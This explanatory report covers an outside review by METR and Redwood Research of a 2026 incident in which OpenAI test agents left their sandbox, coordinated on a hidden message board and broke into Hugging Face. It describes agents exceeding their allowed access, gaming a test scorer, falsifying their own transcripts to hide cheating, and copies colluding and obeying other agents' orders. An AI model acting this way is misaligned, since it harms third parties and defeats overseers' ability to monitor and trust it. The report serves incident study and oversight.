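# Independent external review of an AI agent that reached real services: what METR, Redwood Research and other outside evaluators examine

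## The Hugging Face incident and the organisations that investigated it

In an independent external review of an AI agent incident, people who do not work for the developer examine a case in which an AI system reached computer services it had no permission to use. They try to establish what the system did, what it used to get in, and why it acted as it did. The developer normally holds most of the records that could answer these questions, but it also has a commercial and legal interest in the answers, which is a good reason to have outsiders investigate.

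In the summer of 2026, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the records of OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could break into software. During the tests, they got out of their closed environment and reached the internet. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to leave the environment or break into Hugging Face, and the company worked out that its own models were responsible only a week after the break-in had ended. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) set out the findings on 26 August, the day OpenAI published its own technical report.

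### The test and its setting

An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. An agent run is one agent's work on one task, from start to finish. A developer can start thousands of runs in parallel from a single model. In July, OpenAI started tens of thousands, some with budgets large enough to last for days. Most of the agents in this incident were therefore copies of the same model, each working on its own task and supposed to be unaware of the others.

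The tasks came from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each task gives the agent a piece of software with a known weakness. The agent must exploit that particular weakness and retrieve a flag, a string of data that serves as proof of success. A program called the scorer then checks whether the agent passed. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that stop its public models from doing dangerous cyber work, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

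The test's developers estimate that roughly 30 to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved by the required route, a figure that Wijk and colleagues repeat. The developers did not make these tasks impossible on purpose, but it can be hard to tell whether a given weakness leads to a solution. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents went on to discuss with one another. An agent with an impossible task and days to work on it could either give up or look for a way to cheat, and OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up.

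Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems and the internet. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI provided a package repository, an internal server that fetched software from the internet and supplied it to the sandboxes. The repository was a copy of JFrog Artifactory, a commercial product, which OpenAI ran on its own machines. It was a weak point in two ways. Many sandboxes shared it and it did not keep its users apart, so an agent could notice traces of other agents at work. It was also connected to the internet, so an agent that found a way to misuse it could reach the internet too.

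Once there, the agents needed credentials, which are passwords, tokens or keys that a service accepts as proof of the right to use it. People sometimes leave working credentials in public files by mistake, and the agents found a number of them belonging to Hugging Face users.

Investigators can describe all this in detail because OpenAI had kept transcripts. A transcript records the agent's reasoning, its actions and the outputs of its tools during one run. The reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it acts or answers. After an ordinary break-in, an investigator has logs of what the intruder did and must infer the purpose from them. Here the reviewers could also read what the models wrote about their purpose as they worked. When Wijk and colleagues write that an agent believed or wanted something, their evidence is usually this reasoning.

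### From 7 to 21 July 2026

In May and June, before the events of July, agents in OpenAI's training runs had used the package repository to leave notes for one another and to reach the internet. OpenAI concedes that some of these early signals could have prompted a quicker response. By 4 July the agents were making so many requests that the repository stopped working. OpenAI replaced it with a clean copy on 6 July, which erased the notes. The people running the response did not yet realise that the notes mattered.

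Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The new repository's defences soon failed. The table of events in OpenAI's technical report lists an agent reaching a public website at 00:06 on 8 July (all times here are UTC).

Later on 8 July the agents again began to communicate through the repository, using what the reviewers call a message board. No one at OpenAI had approved it. The two main accounts differ slightly on when it started. OpenAI's table lists the first entry at 16:01. Wijk and colleagues found a small early board that was active by 17:00, and date the first message on the more important board to about 23:00. They also found that the agent that posted this message had discovered about seven hours earlier that it could write to that part of the repository, and had made test entries there. The 16:01 entry may well be one of those tests.

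That agent took the name PHASEONE10841 from its task. It had concluded that the task was impossible, and in its first message it asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. That would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But some agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also inspect their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag in an unintended way. So from 9 July, agents on the board put much of their effort into defeating a check that OpenAI was not running. One agent with an unusually large budget took over PHASEONE10841's notes and assigned work to hundreds of others. On the same day, agents took control of an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing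 company, was running on Modal's machines. They later used it as a base.

At about 09:40 on 10 July, an agent found working credentials of Hugging Face users exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. For the rest of the day, agents requested access to private datasets, with mixed success. Accounts differ on what they were looking for. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described models determined to get the test's solutions. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026) that the agents already had a way to generate the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

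The attack on Hugging Face's production systems, the machines that run its live service, began early on Saturday 11 July. At 04:38 one of these machines returned internal data, including credentials, to an agent. Another agent did the same and posted what it had done, and over the following hours hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join in. Around 16:00 an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Starting from that server, the agents gained administrator-level access in several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together, in under 13 hours. OpenAI later found that its agents had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

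At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process shut the runs down, since no agent had mentioned that a shared budget was about to run out. The remaining agents carried on, taking more credentials and source code until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

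Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It had established that an autonomous agent system was behind the attack but did not know whose. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) left open whether the model was a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or one that anyone could download. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was affected. At the time, OpenAI's agents were still uncontained inside OpenAI's research network.

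On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about odd activity around the package repository. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs, but did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face. They made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and that it had found the address of OpenAI's package repository in its investigation. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

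### How many agents, and which models

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents using the message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, including about 63,000 separate messages, 6,000 files and a few thousand items that the reviewers could not sort with confidence. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

These numbers are small compared with the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, most of which never used the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, however, the reviewers found that over 90% joined in, although some may have helped only briefly before moving on to something else. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of everything on the board was about Hugging Face.

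*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a passage from Hugging Face's technical timeline of the same events. The passage gives about 17,600 attacker actions, in some 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. This total is a minimum because it includes only the actions that Hugging Face's responders managed to recover. It cannot be compared with the 70,000 messages and files, because it counts what agents did rather than what they sent to one another.

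About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased OpenAI model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The reviewers allow that a small fraction of the activity may have come from other models. Wijk and colleagues call the unreleased model HPIM, from OpenAI's phrase "highly-persistent internal model", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it Internal Model 1. This section calls it the internal research model. OpenAI describes it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, trained among other things to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents, and never meant for release. As the reviewers understand it, nobody built the model to misbehave, though some laboratories do train models with dangerous tendencies in order to study them.

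The experimental model was responsible for only part of the incident. By OpenAI's account, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated the decisive break-in on a second Hugging Face server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. These agents ran the same model that customers use, but without its cyber filters and with other safeguards reduced, so their conduct is weak evidence of how the product behaves in ordinary use.

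The count of two models covers only the attack on Hugging Face, not later events. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access to OpenAI's package repository using material that earlier agents had left there. OpenAI says that model belongs to the same family as Astra, its next release at the time, but had different final training.

### Who investigated, and what each set out to establish

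Hugging Face's own responders investigated first. They had to stop the intruder and find every system it had reached, every credential it had taken and every customer whose data it might have seen. They brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the matter to the police. Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it had used AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and had completed in hours a reconstruction that would usually take days.

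The responders reconstructed the incident from Hugging Face's own platform logs and logs that the agents had left on an outside sandbox. A service owner can learn a great deal from such logs about what happened to its machines, but much less about the intruder. Hugging Face did not have the agents' transcripts when it wrote its first account, so it could not have said that the attackers were taking a test.

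A fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, followed in late July. Willison (2026) thought it detailed enough to double as a course in modern security. It ran to 23 pages, and OpenAI contributed to it (Fortune, 2026), so the victim's account and the laboratory's were no longer fully separate.

OpenAI investigated how its agents had got out, what else they had reached and why its safeguards had failed. It engaged CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to assist its outside lawyers. According to a 29 July update to OpenAI's disclosure, CrowdStrike's task was to validate OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done in its own network and Hugging Face's, and of the effect on other parties. OpenAI drew on this work to validate key findings in its technical report. Such an arrangement is standard after a serious intrusion and brings in outside expertise, but the client still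 writes the public account.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to assess the behaviour of the models, not to retrace the intrusion machine by machine. Both are non-profits, and neither is a computer forensics firm. METR measures what AI models can do on their own and what dangers might follow. Redwood Research studies how developers can keep control of AI models that may be working against them.

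Three people did the work. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are on METR's staff; Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's Chief Scientist and took part under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises, on terms agreed with the company on 29 July, and had seven questions to answer:

- which models were involved, and whether any were not intended for production;
- what instructions the agents had received;
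- what the agents did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned, and how that changed over time;
- whether they took steps to conceal their actions;
- whether they collaborated, and how;
- whether the design of ExploitGym contributed to what happened.

Four of the seven questions would apply to a human intruder with little change, but those about models and test design would not. Answering the question about reasoning would ordinarily depend on a confession, but here the reviewers could look for an answer in about 1,300 transcripts.

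The accounts of the incident are not fully independent of one another. Wijk and colleagues relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some of the technical detail about Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's report drew on the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, who did not see the report before publication or check its claims. All the accounts have agents running commands on Hugging Face's servers from the afternoon of 11 July. This agreement is reassuring, but it does not amount to separate confirmations by investigators who each started from their own evidence. The report by Wijk and colleagues carries the most independent weight on the agents' reasoning and interactions with one another, because the three reviewers read the raw records themselves or had AI models read them.

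## Agreeing the scope, the access and the right to publish

The technology newsletter Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish as much about the incident as it did, or give METR and Redwood access. The reviewers therefore had to negotiate what they could ask, see and publish. Readers need to know these terms, because a point the reviewers don't mention may simply have been outside the agreement.

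### METR's proposal of 28 July

A day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents of this kind. It wanted AI companies to log cases where agents act against the intentions of their developers or users, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that METR wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least to review them closely. In May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents involving agents from several major developers.

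The proposal is about propensities, meaning what a model is inclined to do rather than what it can do. A break-in proves that an agent was able to break in, but not whether it would do so again in a different setting or would have stopped short of something worse.

METR's list begins with the basic facts investigators should establish: which models were involved and in what conditions, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether copies of a model colluded. Complete transcripts and staff interviews should provide most of this information.

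METR also wanted to know whether the agents would have been willing to do worse in other circumstances. Transcripts are a poor guide to this because they record only what happened. Investigators would have to run the same model again in similar situations. For instance, they could make the likely harm to a third party more obvious and check whether the agent still went ahead.

The remaining questions are about what caused the misbehaviour. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success and so makes it more likely to repeat what it did. If a model succeeds by cheating and nobody notices, it can learn to cheat. METR wanted investigators to ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. For this they would need to search the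 training data with a classifier, here a model prompted to recognise one kind of behaviour, and count how often similar incidents had occurred. A more thorough investigation would include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and study how the model's behaviour changes.

METR accepted that all this could take weeks or months. It suggested that a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner, and the agreement with OpenAI was for an investigation of that kind.

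### The questions in the agreement, and those left out

Wijk and colleagues report that six of the seven agreed questions closely resemble questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The table compares the proposal with the agreement and lists the kind of access each question would need.

| Question | Access needed | Agreement of 29 July |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and with what instructions? | Transcripts, interviews | In scope |
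| What did the agents do, and how did their reasoning change? | Complete transcripts | In scope |
| Did they try to deceive people? | Complete transcripts | In scope, worded as concealing their actions |
| Did copies of a model collude? | Complete transcripts | In scope, worded as collaboration |
| Did the safeguards work? | Interviews, records of the safeguards | Out of scope (METR's proposal asked which were active) |
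| Was this part of a wider pattern? | Records of other incidents, training data | Out of scope |
| Would the agents have done worse? | The models themselves | Out of scope |
| How did the behaviour arise in training? | Training data, ablation tests | Out of scope |
| Would the planned remedies work? | The models, details of training | Out of scope |
| Did the design of ExploitGym contribute? | Transcripts, the test itself | In scope, at OpenAI's request |

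Apart from safeguards, the scope followed a fairly clear rule. The agreement covered questions that a reader of transcripts could hope to answer and excluded those that required access to the model or its training data.

The reviewers benefited from a change to the wording of one question. METR's proposal, as The Decoder summarises it, was to examine whether agents tried to deceive people, but the agreed question was whether they took active steps to conceal their actions from anyone or anything. The agents in this incident put great effort into fooling the scorer and showed little sign of trying to fool humans, so a question about people alone would have left much of the most worrying behaviour only marginally in scope.

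OpenAI's additional question was reasonable, and the answer was that the test did contribute. Besides the pressure of the impossible tasks, Wijk and colleagues point to the tasks' subject matter. The tasks involve weaknesses in existing software, so an agent often thinks of downloading other versions, which leads it towards the package repository. But the agreement had no matching question about OpenAI's monitoring or its decision to connect the repository to the internet. On LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety discuss new research, two commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* concluded that developers should stop using ExploitGym. They may be right, but the choice of questions made that lesson much easier to draw than one about OpenAI's safeguards.

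In several places the reviewers found a promising lead but could not follow it. For example, once agents reached the message board, they treated assignments from other agents as instructions. An OpenAI researcher said this might be because the company had trained agents to collaborate with one another in certain cases. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this explanation because it was a question about training. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal research model, citing intellectual property. Readers therefore cannot judge how much this plausible cause mattered.

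OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters for the test. The reviewers think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but checking this was also outside their mandate. They could not investigate whether agents had used the message board to attack organisations other than Hugging Face, or whether the internal research model might have influenced OpenAI's public products indirectly, for example by generating training data for them.

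The agreement also left out the extent of the security compromise, but this was not a concession by METR. Its proposal, as The Decoder describes it, did not include mapping a break-in, and a forensics firm such as CrowdStrike is better placed to do that. The agreement did depart from the proposal by excluding training, willingness to do worse, any wider pattern and remedies. It also excluded safeguards and OpenAI's investigation process. Together, these exclusions produced a review that examines the agents closely and the company hardly at all. OpenAI discusses its own failings in its technical report, but checking that report was also out of scope.

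### The dates

OpenAI set the review period at 26 June to 13 July. It told the reviewers that it chose these dates because a model first gained administrator access to the package repository on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts and Hugging Face's account of when it locked the agents out both supported the end date, but confirming the start date was outside the review's scope.

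According to the full report, the agreement covered nearly three weeks, but almost all the transcripts come from the last week, beginning on 7 July. The reviewers discuss the earlier activity only briefly. In the less exact summary on Redwood's website, Wijk and colleagues give 7 to 13 July as the period that OpenAI had defined, and some readers repeated this as the formal limit.

The narrow window makes it harder to explain what happened inside it. Agents in training runs had been leaving notes for one another since May, so the July agents may have been repeating a habit rather than inventing something new under pressure from an impossible test. A developer could replace a bad test, but a habit from training would carry over into the model's other work. Most of the records that could help decide between these explanations are from May and June.

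The reviewers also had no transcripts from the later part of the incident, when agents went on compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. One LessWrong commenter demanded to know why nobody was investigating this, given that the agents had become cluster administrators.

### Six days on the premises

The original plan allowed two days. The three reviewers began at OpenAI's offices at 6:30 pm California time on 29 July, within hours, or at most a day, of reaching the agreement. They finished at 10 pm on 31 July. OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August, and again for 15 and 16 August.

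The extra visits happened because the reviewers kept writing down what they did not know. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not reach confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had selected the records or how much was missing. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader datasets, but offered to go ahead with what they had if they could describe its limits. OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing records, explaining that collecting everything would take much longer. In the next draft, the reviewers added a more damaging caveat, that the transcripts probably covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI then collected a far more complete set. The reviewers could not compel the company to produce anything, but they could disclose in a published report how thin their evidence was, and it seems likely that this helped.

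The reviewers spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, about eight of them during the first visit. They describe the researchers as forthcoming, and the conversations helped the reviewers understand how the company had assembled the data. The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request each dataset they wanted, and OpenAI's staff extracted it.

The most serious limit on access was that the reviewers could not run the internal research model, which was behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either, because after the incident it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted access to it. These steps had an obvious safety rationale, since the model had just broken into another company, but the model was also the best available evidence of its own inclinations. METR had asked in its proposal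 to run every model involved. Without that access, nobody could have tested whether these agents would have gone further, even if the agreement had allowed the reviewers to examine that question.

LessWrong commenters disagreed about OpenAI's motive. One suspected that the company was mainly protecting research secrets, and saw no good reason to lock out its own researchers permanently. Nothing in the public record settles this. A developer could meet both concerns by keeping such a model in a secure, isolated system where approved investigators can run it, although this would take time to set up and leave some risk.

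METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its standard policy. It did accept free credits for OpenAI's models, which the reviewers needed to search the records, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. The credits were of little use to METR beyond the review, so they are unlikely to have bought a favourable report. The wish to be invited back is a more plausible source of pressure, because METR depends on the cooperation of AI companies for much of its work. It has run pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

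### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI and the reviewers agreed at the outset that the reviewers could describe the general scope and terms of the engagement. OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. It could also comment on the rest of the text, and Wijk and colleagues say they corrected errors and changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

The reviewers wrote part of the first draft at OpenAI's offices, and had to wait until the following morning for the company to send the document to their own accounts. Between 1 and 21 August they submitted six versions, some of them substantially rewritten to account for new evidence. OpenAI responded with feedback, redactions or both on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August. The final report came out on 26 August. It was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes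 technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

For the risk report it published in May, METR let each participating company approve which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but gave none of them editorial control. The terms with OpenAI look similar on paper, because the company could remove confidential facts but could not dictate opinions. That limit protects an incident review less than it seems to, since almost everything the reviewers learned came from inside OpenAI and the right to remove non-public information therefore applies to nearly every page.

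OpenAI used this right most visibly on the agents' chain of thought. The reviewers' private report to the company included more than 100 verbatim extracts, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, again citing intellectual property. The reviewers paraphrased many of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets to distinguish them from the models' own words. They used angle brackets to mark the parts where they were unsure what the original meant.

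This convention is sensible, but a paraphrase is weaker evidence than the original text. The models wrote in a clipped, private shorthand, and conclusions depend heavily on how one reads it. When a reviewer paraphrases a line of reasoning as a plan to deceive, the reader cannot check whether the line supports that reading. After one agent found a better way to falsify the record of its commands, it reasoned about whether this could make a cheat look legitimate. That passage was not among the thirty. The reviewers were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it, so the public has only their impression that the agent had doubts.

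### The redaction statement

The reviewers state on the report's cover that, apart from the redactions they note in the text, OpenAI removed "no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

Readers normally can't tell whether a blacked-out passage hides a trade secret or the main finding, but in this statement someone who had read the passage gives an opinion. The arrangement also discourages a company from suppressing a central fact. When OpenAI removed something, the two sides tried to agree on wording to tell readers about the removal. If they had failed to agree over something important, the reviewers would have had to change the statement, and everyone who opened the report would have seen the warning first.

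But it offers the reviewers' judgement, which a reader can't test. One redaction shows the difficulty. OpenAI's system sometimes reset an agent's computing environment to an earlier state, which wiped the latest part of the transcript. Wijk and colleagues calculated that agents on the message board had lost 7.5% of their running time in this way. They then put the share of lost activity lower, at 3 to 4%, because they thought the calculation overstated the loss. OpenAI redacted their reasons for thinking so. The lower figure is probably about right, since it fits with a separate check on the message board, but readers have to take the reviewers' adjustment on trust.

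The statement is also limited to what was important to the reviewers' conclusions, and the agreement had already restricted what they could draw conclusions about. OpenAI could therefore remove a revealing detail about its training methods without making the statement false. Because there is an exception for redactions noted in the text, important material may also be missing as long as the reviewers have marked the place.

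The statement also does not cover changes in emphasis or tone, or records that the reviewers never received. Information the reviewers did not know could not be redacted from their draft. To find out whether an early draft was harsher, a reader would have to compare the versions, which are not public.

### The dispute over independence

Critics objected to these terms within days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, listed questions the two reports left open, including why the reviewers had only six days on site and why OpenAI had confined them to the attack on Hugging Face. He cited Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope of a crash investigation in this way. Kahn called for a regulator that could make AI companies hand over evidence.

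Some of the LessWrong commenters went further. One wrote that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse future access. This commenter thought OpenAI had gained the good publicity of an outside investigation without submitting to one, but praised the reviewers' work and criticised only OpenAI. The commenter wanted "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", referring to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates air accidents.

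Others defended the exercise. One reader pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the reviewers return when the first records were inadequate. Another, explaining why the forum had featured the report, thought it much better than having only the company's account, but hoped future investigations would be more thorough.

One commenter thought METR should have withdrawn rather than sign a report that could not cover the agents' decision to start working together. The commenter argued that this decision needed explaining more than anything else and that it fell outside the agreed dates. A second commenter made the same point more politely and added that METR had some leverage because OpenAI had already announced the joint work.

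This objection is partly mistaken. The reviewers had transcripts from the agents that set up and organised the July message board, and they quote from them. The criticism does hold for the earlier boards. Even so, it is hard to see what a withdrawal would have achieved. The public would have known that METR was dissatisfied, but not about the 1,200 agents on the message board, or that many of them had tried to falsify their own transcripts.

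Wijk and colleagues explain in a footnote that METR's work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from sharing information about misbehaving models. They knew their report might make developers less willing to call in outsiders after a serious incident. They say these concerns influenced judgement calls they made during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims.

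The admission is unusually candid. If a company can decline to be reviewed, a reviewer who insists on ideal terms may get no access, leaving the public without facts. But the same reasoning could justify almost any concession, and the reviewers don't identify the decisions it affected. The best evidence that they kept their independence is what they published. Their finding about motive departed from OpenAI's first account, and the evidence of tampering was unflattering to its models. However, these findings are all about the agents. The agreement excluded decisions by OpenAI's management, so the review doesn't show whether METR would have been equally blunt about them.

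### How air accident investigators work

Common Dreams quotes two authors, Arnold and Llerena, who see the NTSB as a model because it can issue subpoenas and has wide powers to investigate. As far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony after a serious AI incident and bring in outside experts such as METR. They concede that this break-in was less serious than a plane crash.

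With such powers, investigators could have set their own dates, demanded the training records from May and June, and ordered OpenAI to keep the internal research model available for testing.

The board's regulations still let it make an aircraft's manufacturer and operator parties to an investigation, because their engineers know the aircraft better than anyone else. The board's investigators direct the work. The companies may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them, and they need the board's approval to release information about the investigation. They can submit proposed findings, but the board alone determines the probable cause.

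The METR and Redwood reviewers' reliance on OpenAI's researchers, and their acceptance of corrections from them, is not a flaw in the review, since air accident investigators also depend on the people who built the aircraft. The difference is that OpenAI decided which questions and dates to include and cleared the text for publication, whereas an aircraft manufacturer takes part on the investigating board's terms.

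The board publishes much of the material from its investigations, but it has long kept cockpit voice recordings from the public. NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) describes how, after the crash of a UPS aircraft, people used AI tools to turn spectrograms, which are images of sound, back into approximate cockpit audio. One of them said it took him about ten minutes. The board temporarily withdrew the public files on all its investigations, including that one, while it reviewed what they might reveal.

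An investigator can therefore be independent without publishing everything. OpenAI's caution about raw reasoning is also easier to understand, since a document can reveal more than its publisher intended. But the NTSB withholds recordings from investigations of others, whereas OpenAI was the subject of this review and also decided which of its secrets to keep out of it. A third party could rule on disputed redactions, which would protect real trade secrets without leaving the decision to the company.

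METR has reason to worry about discouraging invitations only because it needs them. An agency with compulsory powers could open an investigation without an invitation, so it would not have to soften a draft to be invited again. But companies might keep fewer records if they expected investigators to demand them. The NTSB's approach depends on recorders that aircraft must carry, and any AI equivalent would probably need a similar rule about keeping transcripts.

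## Obtaining the records and measuring what is missing

Even a thousand transcripts could leave out most of what happened. OpenAI's staff extracted all the records the reviewers received, so the reviewers put much of their effort into assessing completeness, the share of the relevant activity that those records contained. The Decoder reports that METR had wanted complete transcripts and that OpenAI's first batch fell far short.

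### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The reviewers began on 29 July with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a reconstructed set of about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and before the visit ended OpenAI provided about 200 more selected transcripts, for a total of about 285, and a full copy of the board with some 1.2 million entries. The full copy arrived late on the last day, so the reviewers had very little time with it before they wrote their first draft.

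On their second visit, in early August, the reviewers had the same 285 or so transcripts but more time. They decoded files that agents had sent one another and began tracing messages to the agents that wrote them. They also learned how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts, and their own tests suggested that most of the attack was missing from them. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had found with a single search. Some were already in the earlier set, and the two sets together contained about 1,300 different transcripts.

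The larger set corrected some basic misunderstandings. Wijk and colleagues had first taken "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages to mean a phase of some large project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually belonging to the one that coordinated much of the cheating. They had also been unsure whether each name on the board belonged to one consistent agent, and became more confident that it usually did once they could trace almost any message to its author. Until then they had been unable to judge how sophisticated the agents' coordination was.

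### What the copy of the board contains

The agents used directory names as messages, creating the directories in a part of the package repository that normally stores copies of downloaded software. OpenAI copied this area on 20 July, when it held about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million of the names began with "zz". The reviewers think the agents chose this prefix because their usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order, which put the messages at the top.

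The reviewers worked directly with only the "zz" entries. To check whether they were missing other messages, they examined the remaining 18.8 million entries with help from an OpenAI researcher and saw nothing that looked like deliberate communication. Based on a random sample picked by an AI model, they believe that over 90% of these entries came from agents trying to cheat on cyber tests and less than 5% from ordinary use of the repository.

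The board's 1.2 million entries represent far fewer messages, because directory names have a character limit and agents had to split files into pieces to send them. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files spread across 1,048,169 entries, or about 180 entries per file, which make up 87% of the board. The reviewers could not sort another 82,000 or so entries and suspect that most of them are also pieces of files. That leaves roughly 71,000 messages and automated logs. The 150,000 entries in the first batch were only an eighth of the board, but they could have included a much larger share of the conversation.

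The published total of about 63,000 messages for the review period seems to leave out about 6,900 automated logs and messages that coordinated work, such as orders to wait, since the other three categories of message add up to 63,363. The difference has little effect on the findings.

### Why the search rule matters

OpenAI told the reviewers it had assembled the early transcripts by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps". These included mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses and internal systems, the weaknesses agents had exploited, the application on Modal's machines, and the message board. The reviewers withheld some other search terms because those terms would identify companies not publicly connected to the incident.

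Selecting transcripts this way makes sense for a security team that needs to know how an intruder got in, but it is a poor way to study how a large group of agents behaved. If a reviewer used only transcripts that mention Hugging Face's internal systems to estimate what share of the agents on the board joined the attack, almost every agent in the set would be an attacker, and the estimate would be close to 100% whatever the true share was. The later set avoided this problem because it included agents that had used the board but had not joined the attack.

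A search for known signs of intrusion also tends to find what the searcher already knows about. It could miss an agent that helped the attackers by writing a tool or handing out work without mentioning Hugging Face. On 13 July, for example, one agent introduced digital signatures so that others could check who had sent an instruction. This was an important step in the agents' coordination, but the agent's transcript was not in the early set.

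The reviewers also could not reconstruct how OpenAI had selected these transcripts. Its search terms included the location of the message board, and a later search for that location alone produced 1,196 transcripts. OpenAI must therefore have narrowed its first results further or searched fewer runs. Nothing suggests that it hid transcripts on purpose. But staff trying to help will pick the transcripts that seem important to them, and the reviewers had come to judge that for themselves.

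The search for the third visit was much simpler. OpenAI took the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the two models known to be involved, and collected every one that contained the board's location followed by "zz". The search returned 1,074 transcripts from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewers had proposed a similar process to OpenAI.

This rule is better because it leaves no room for judgement about individual transcripts. It picks up any agent that came across the board, even one that only read the messages and did nothing wrong. Because Wijk and colleagues published the rule, readers can also work out what it would miss, such as an agent that attacked Hugging Face without finding the board. The reviewers still had to trust OpenAI to run the search properly, but they could test the result.

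The total of 1,196 is close to the reviewers' count of about 1,200 agents on the board. That count probably comes from the same transcripts, so the match isn't evidence that the set is complete.

Some published findings still rest on the early selection. The reviewers' evidence that agents knew they were doing something unintended comes from checks of 10 to 30 transcripts, often picked at random from the 285. Their examples of agents evading automated security checks also date from the second visit. Such examples prove that the behaviour occurred, but they are weak evidence of how common it was among all the agents on the board.

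### Tracing messages to the agents that wrote them

The reviewers used the message board to measure how complete the transcripts were. Every message on the board came from some agent's run, whether or not OpenAI had supplied that run's transcript. If the transcripts were complete, the reviewers should have been able to pick any message and find the transcript in which an agent wrote it.

The final version of the test had four steps:

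1. Take the messages posted between 7 and 13 July, leaving out pieces of files.
2. Draw 100 of them at random.
3. For each one, search all the transcripts for the action that wrote it.
4. Count how many searches succeed.

Auditors use a similar method when they pick delivery notes at random and check that each sale appears in a company's accounts. They can't start from the accounts, because unrecorded sales won't appear there. Wijk and colleagues make the same point about a database of roughly 110,000 messages, which they built from the transcripts and used for several of their charts. The database includes each message's context, but it can't be used to find missing transcripts, because every message in it came from a transcript they already had.

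The reviewers first ran the test on the early set of about 285 transcripts. They drew 100 messages and used the surrounding context to decide which ones concerned the attack on Hugging Face. Fifteen did, and the reviewers found the author for only three. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found the author for six of the same 15.

A failed search can mean either that the transcript is missing or that the searcher overlooked the right passage. OpenAI's search doubled the number of matches without adding any transcripts, so the reviewers' first result had understated what they had.

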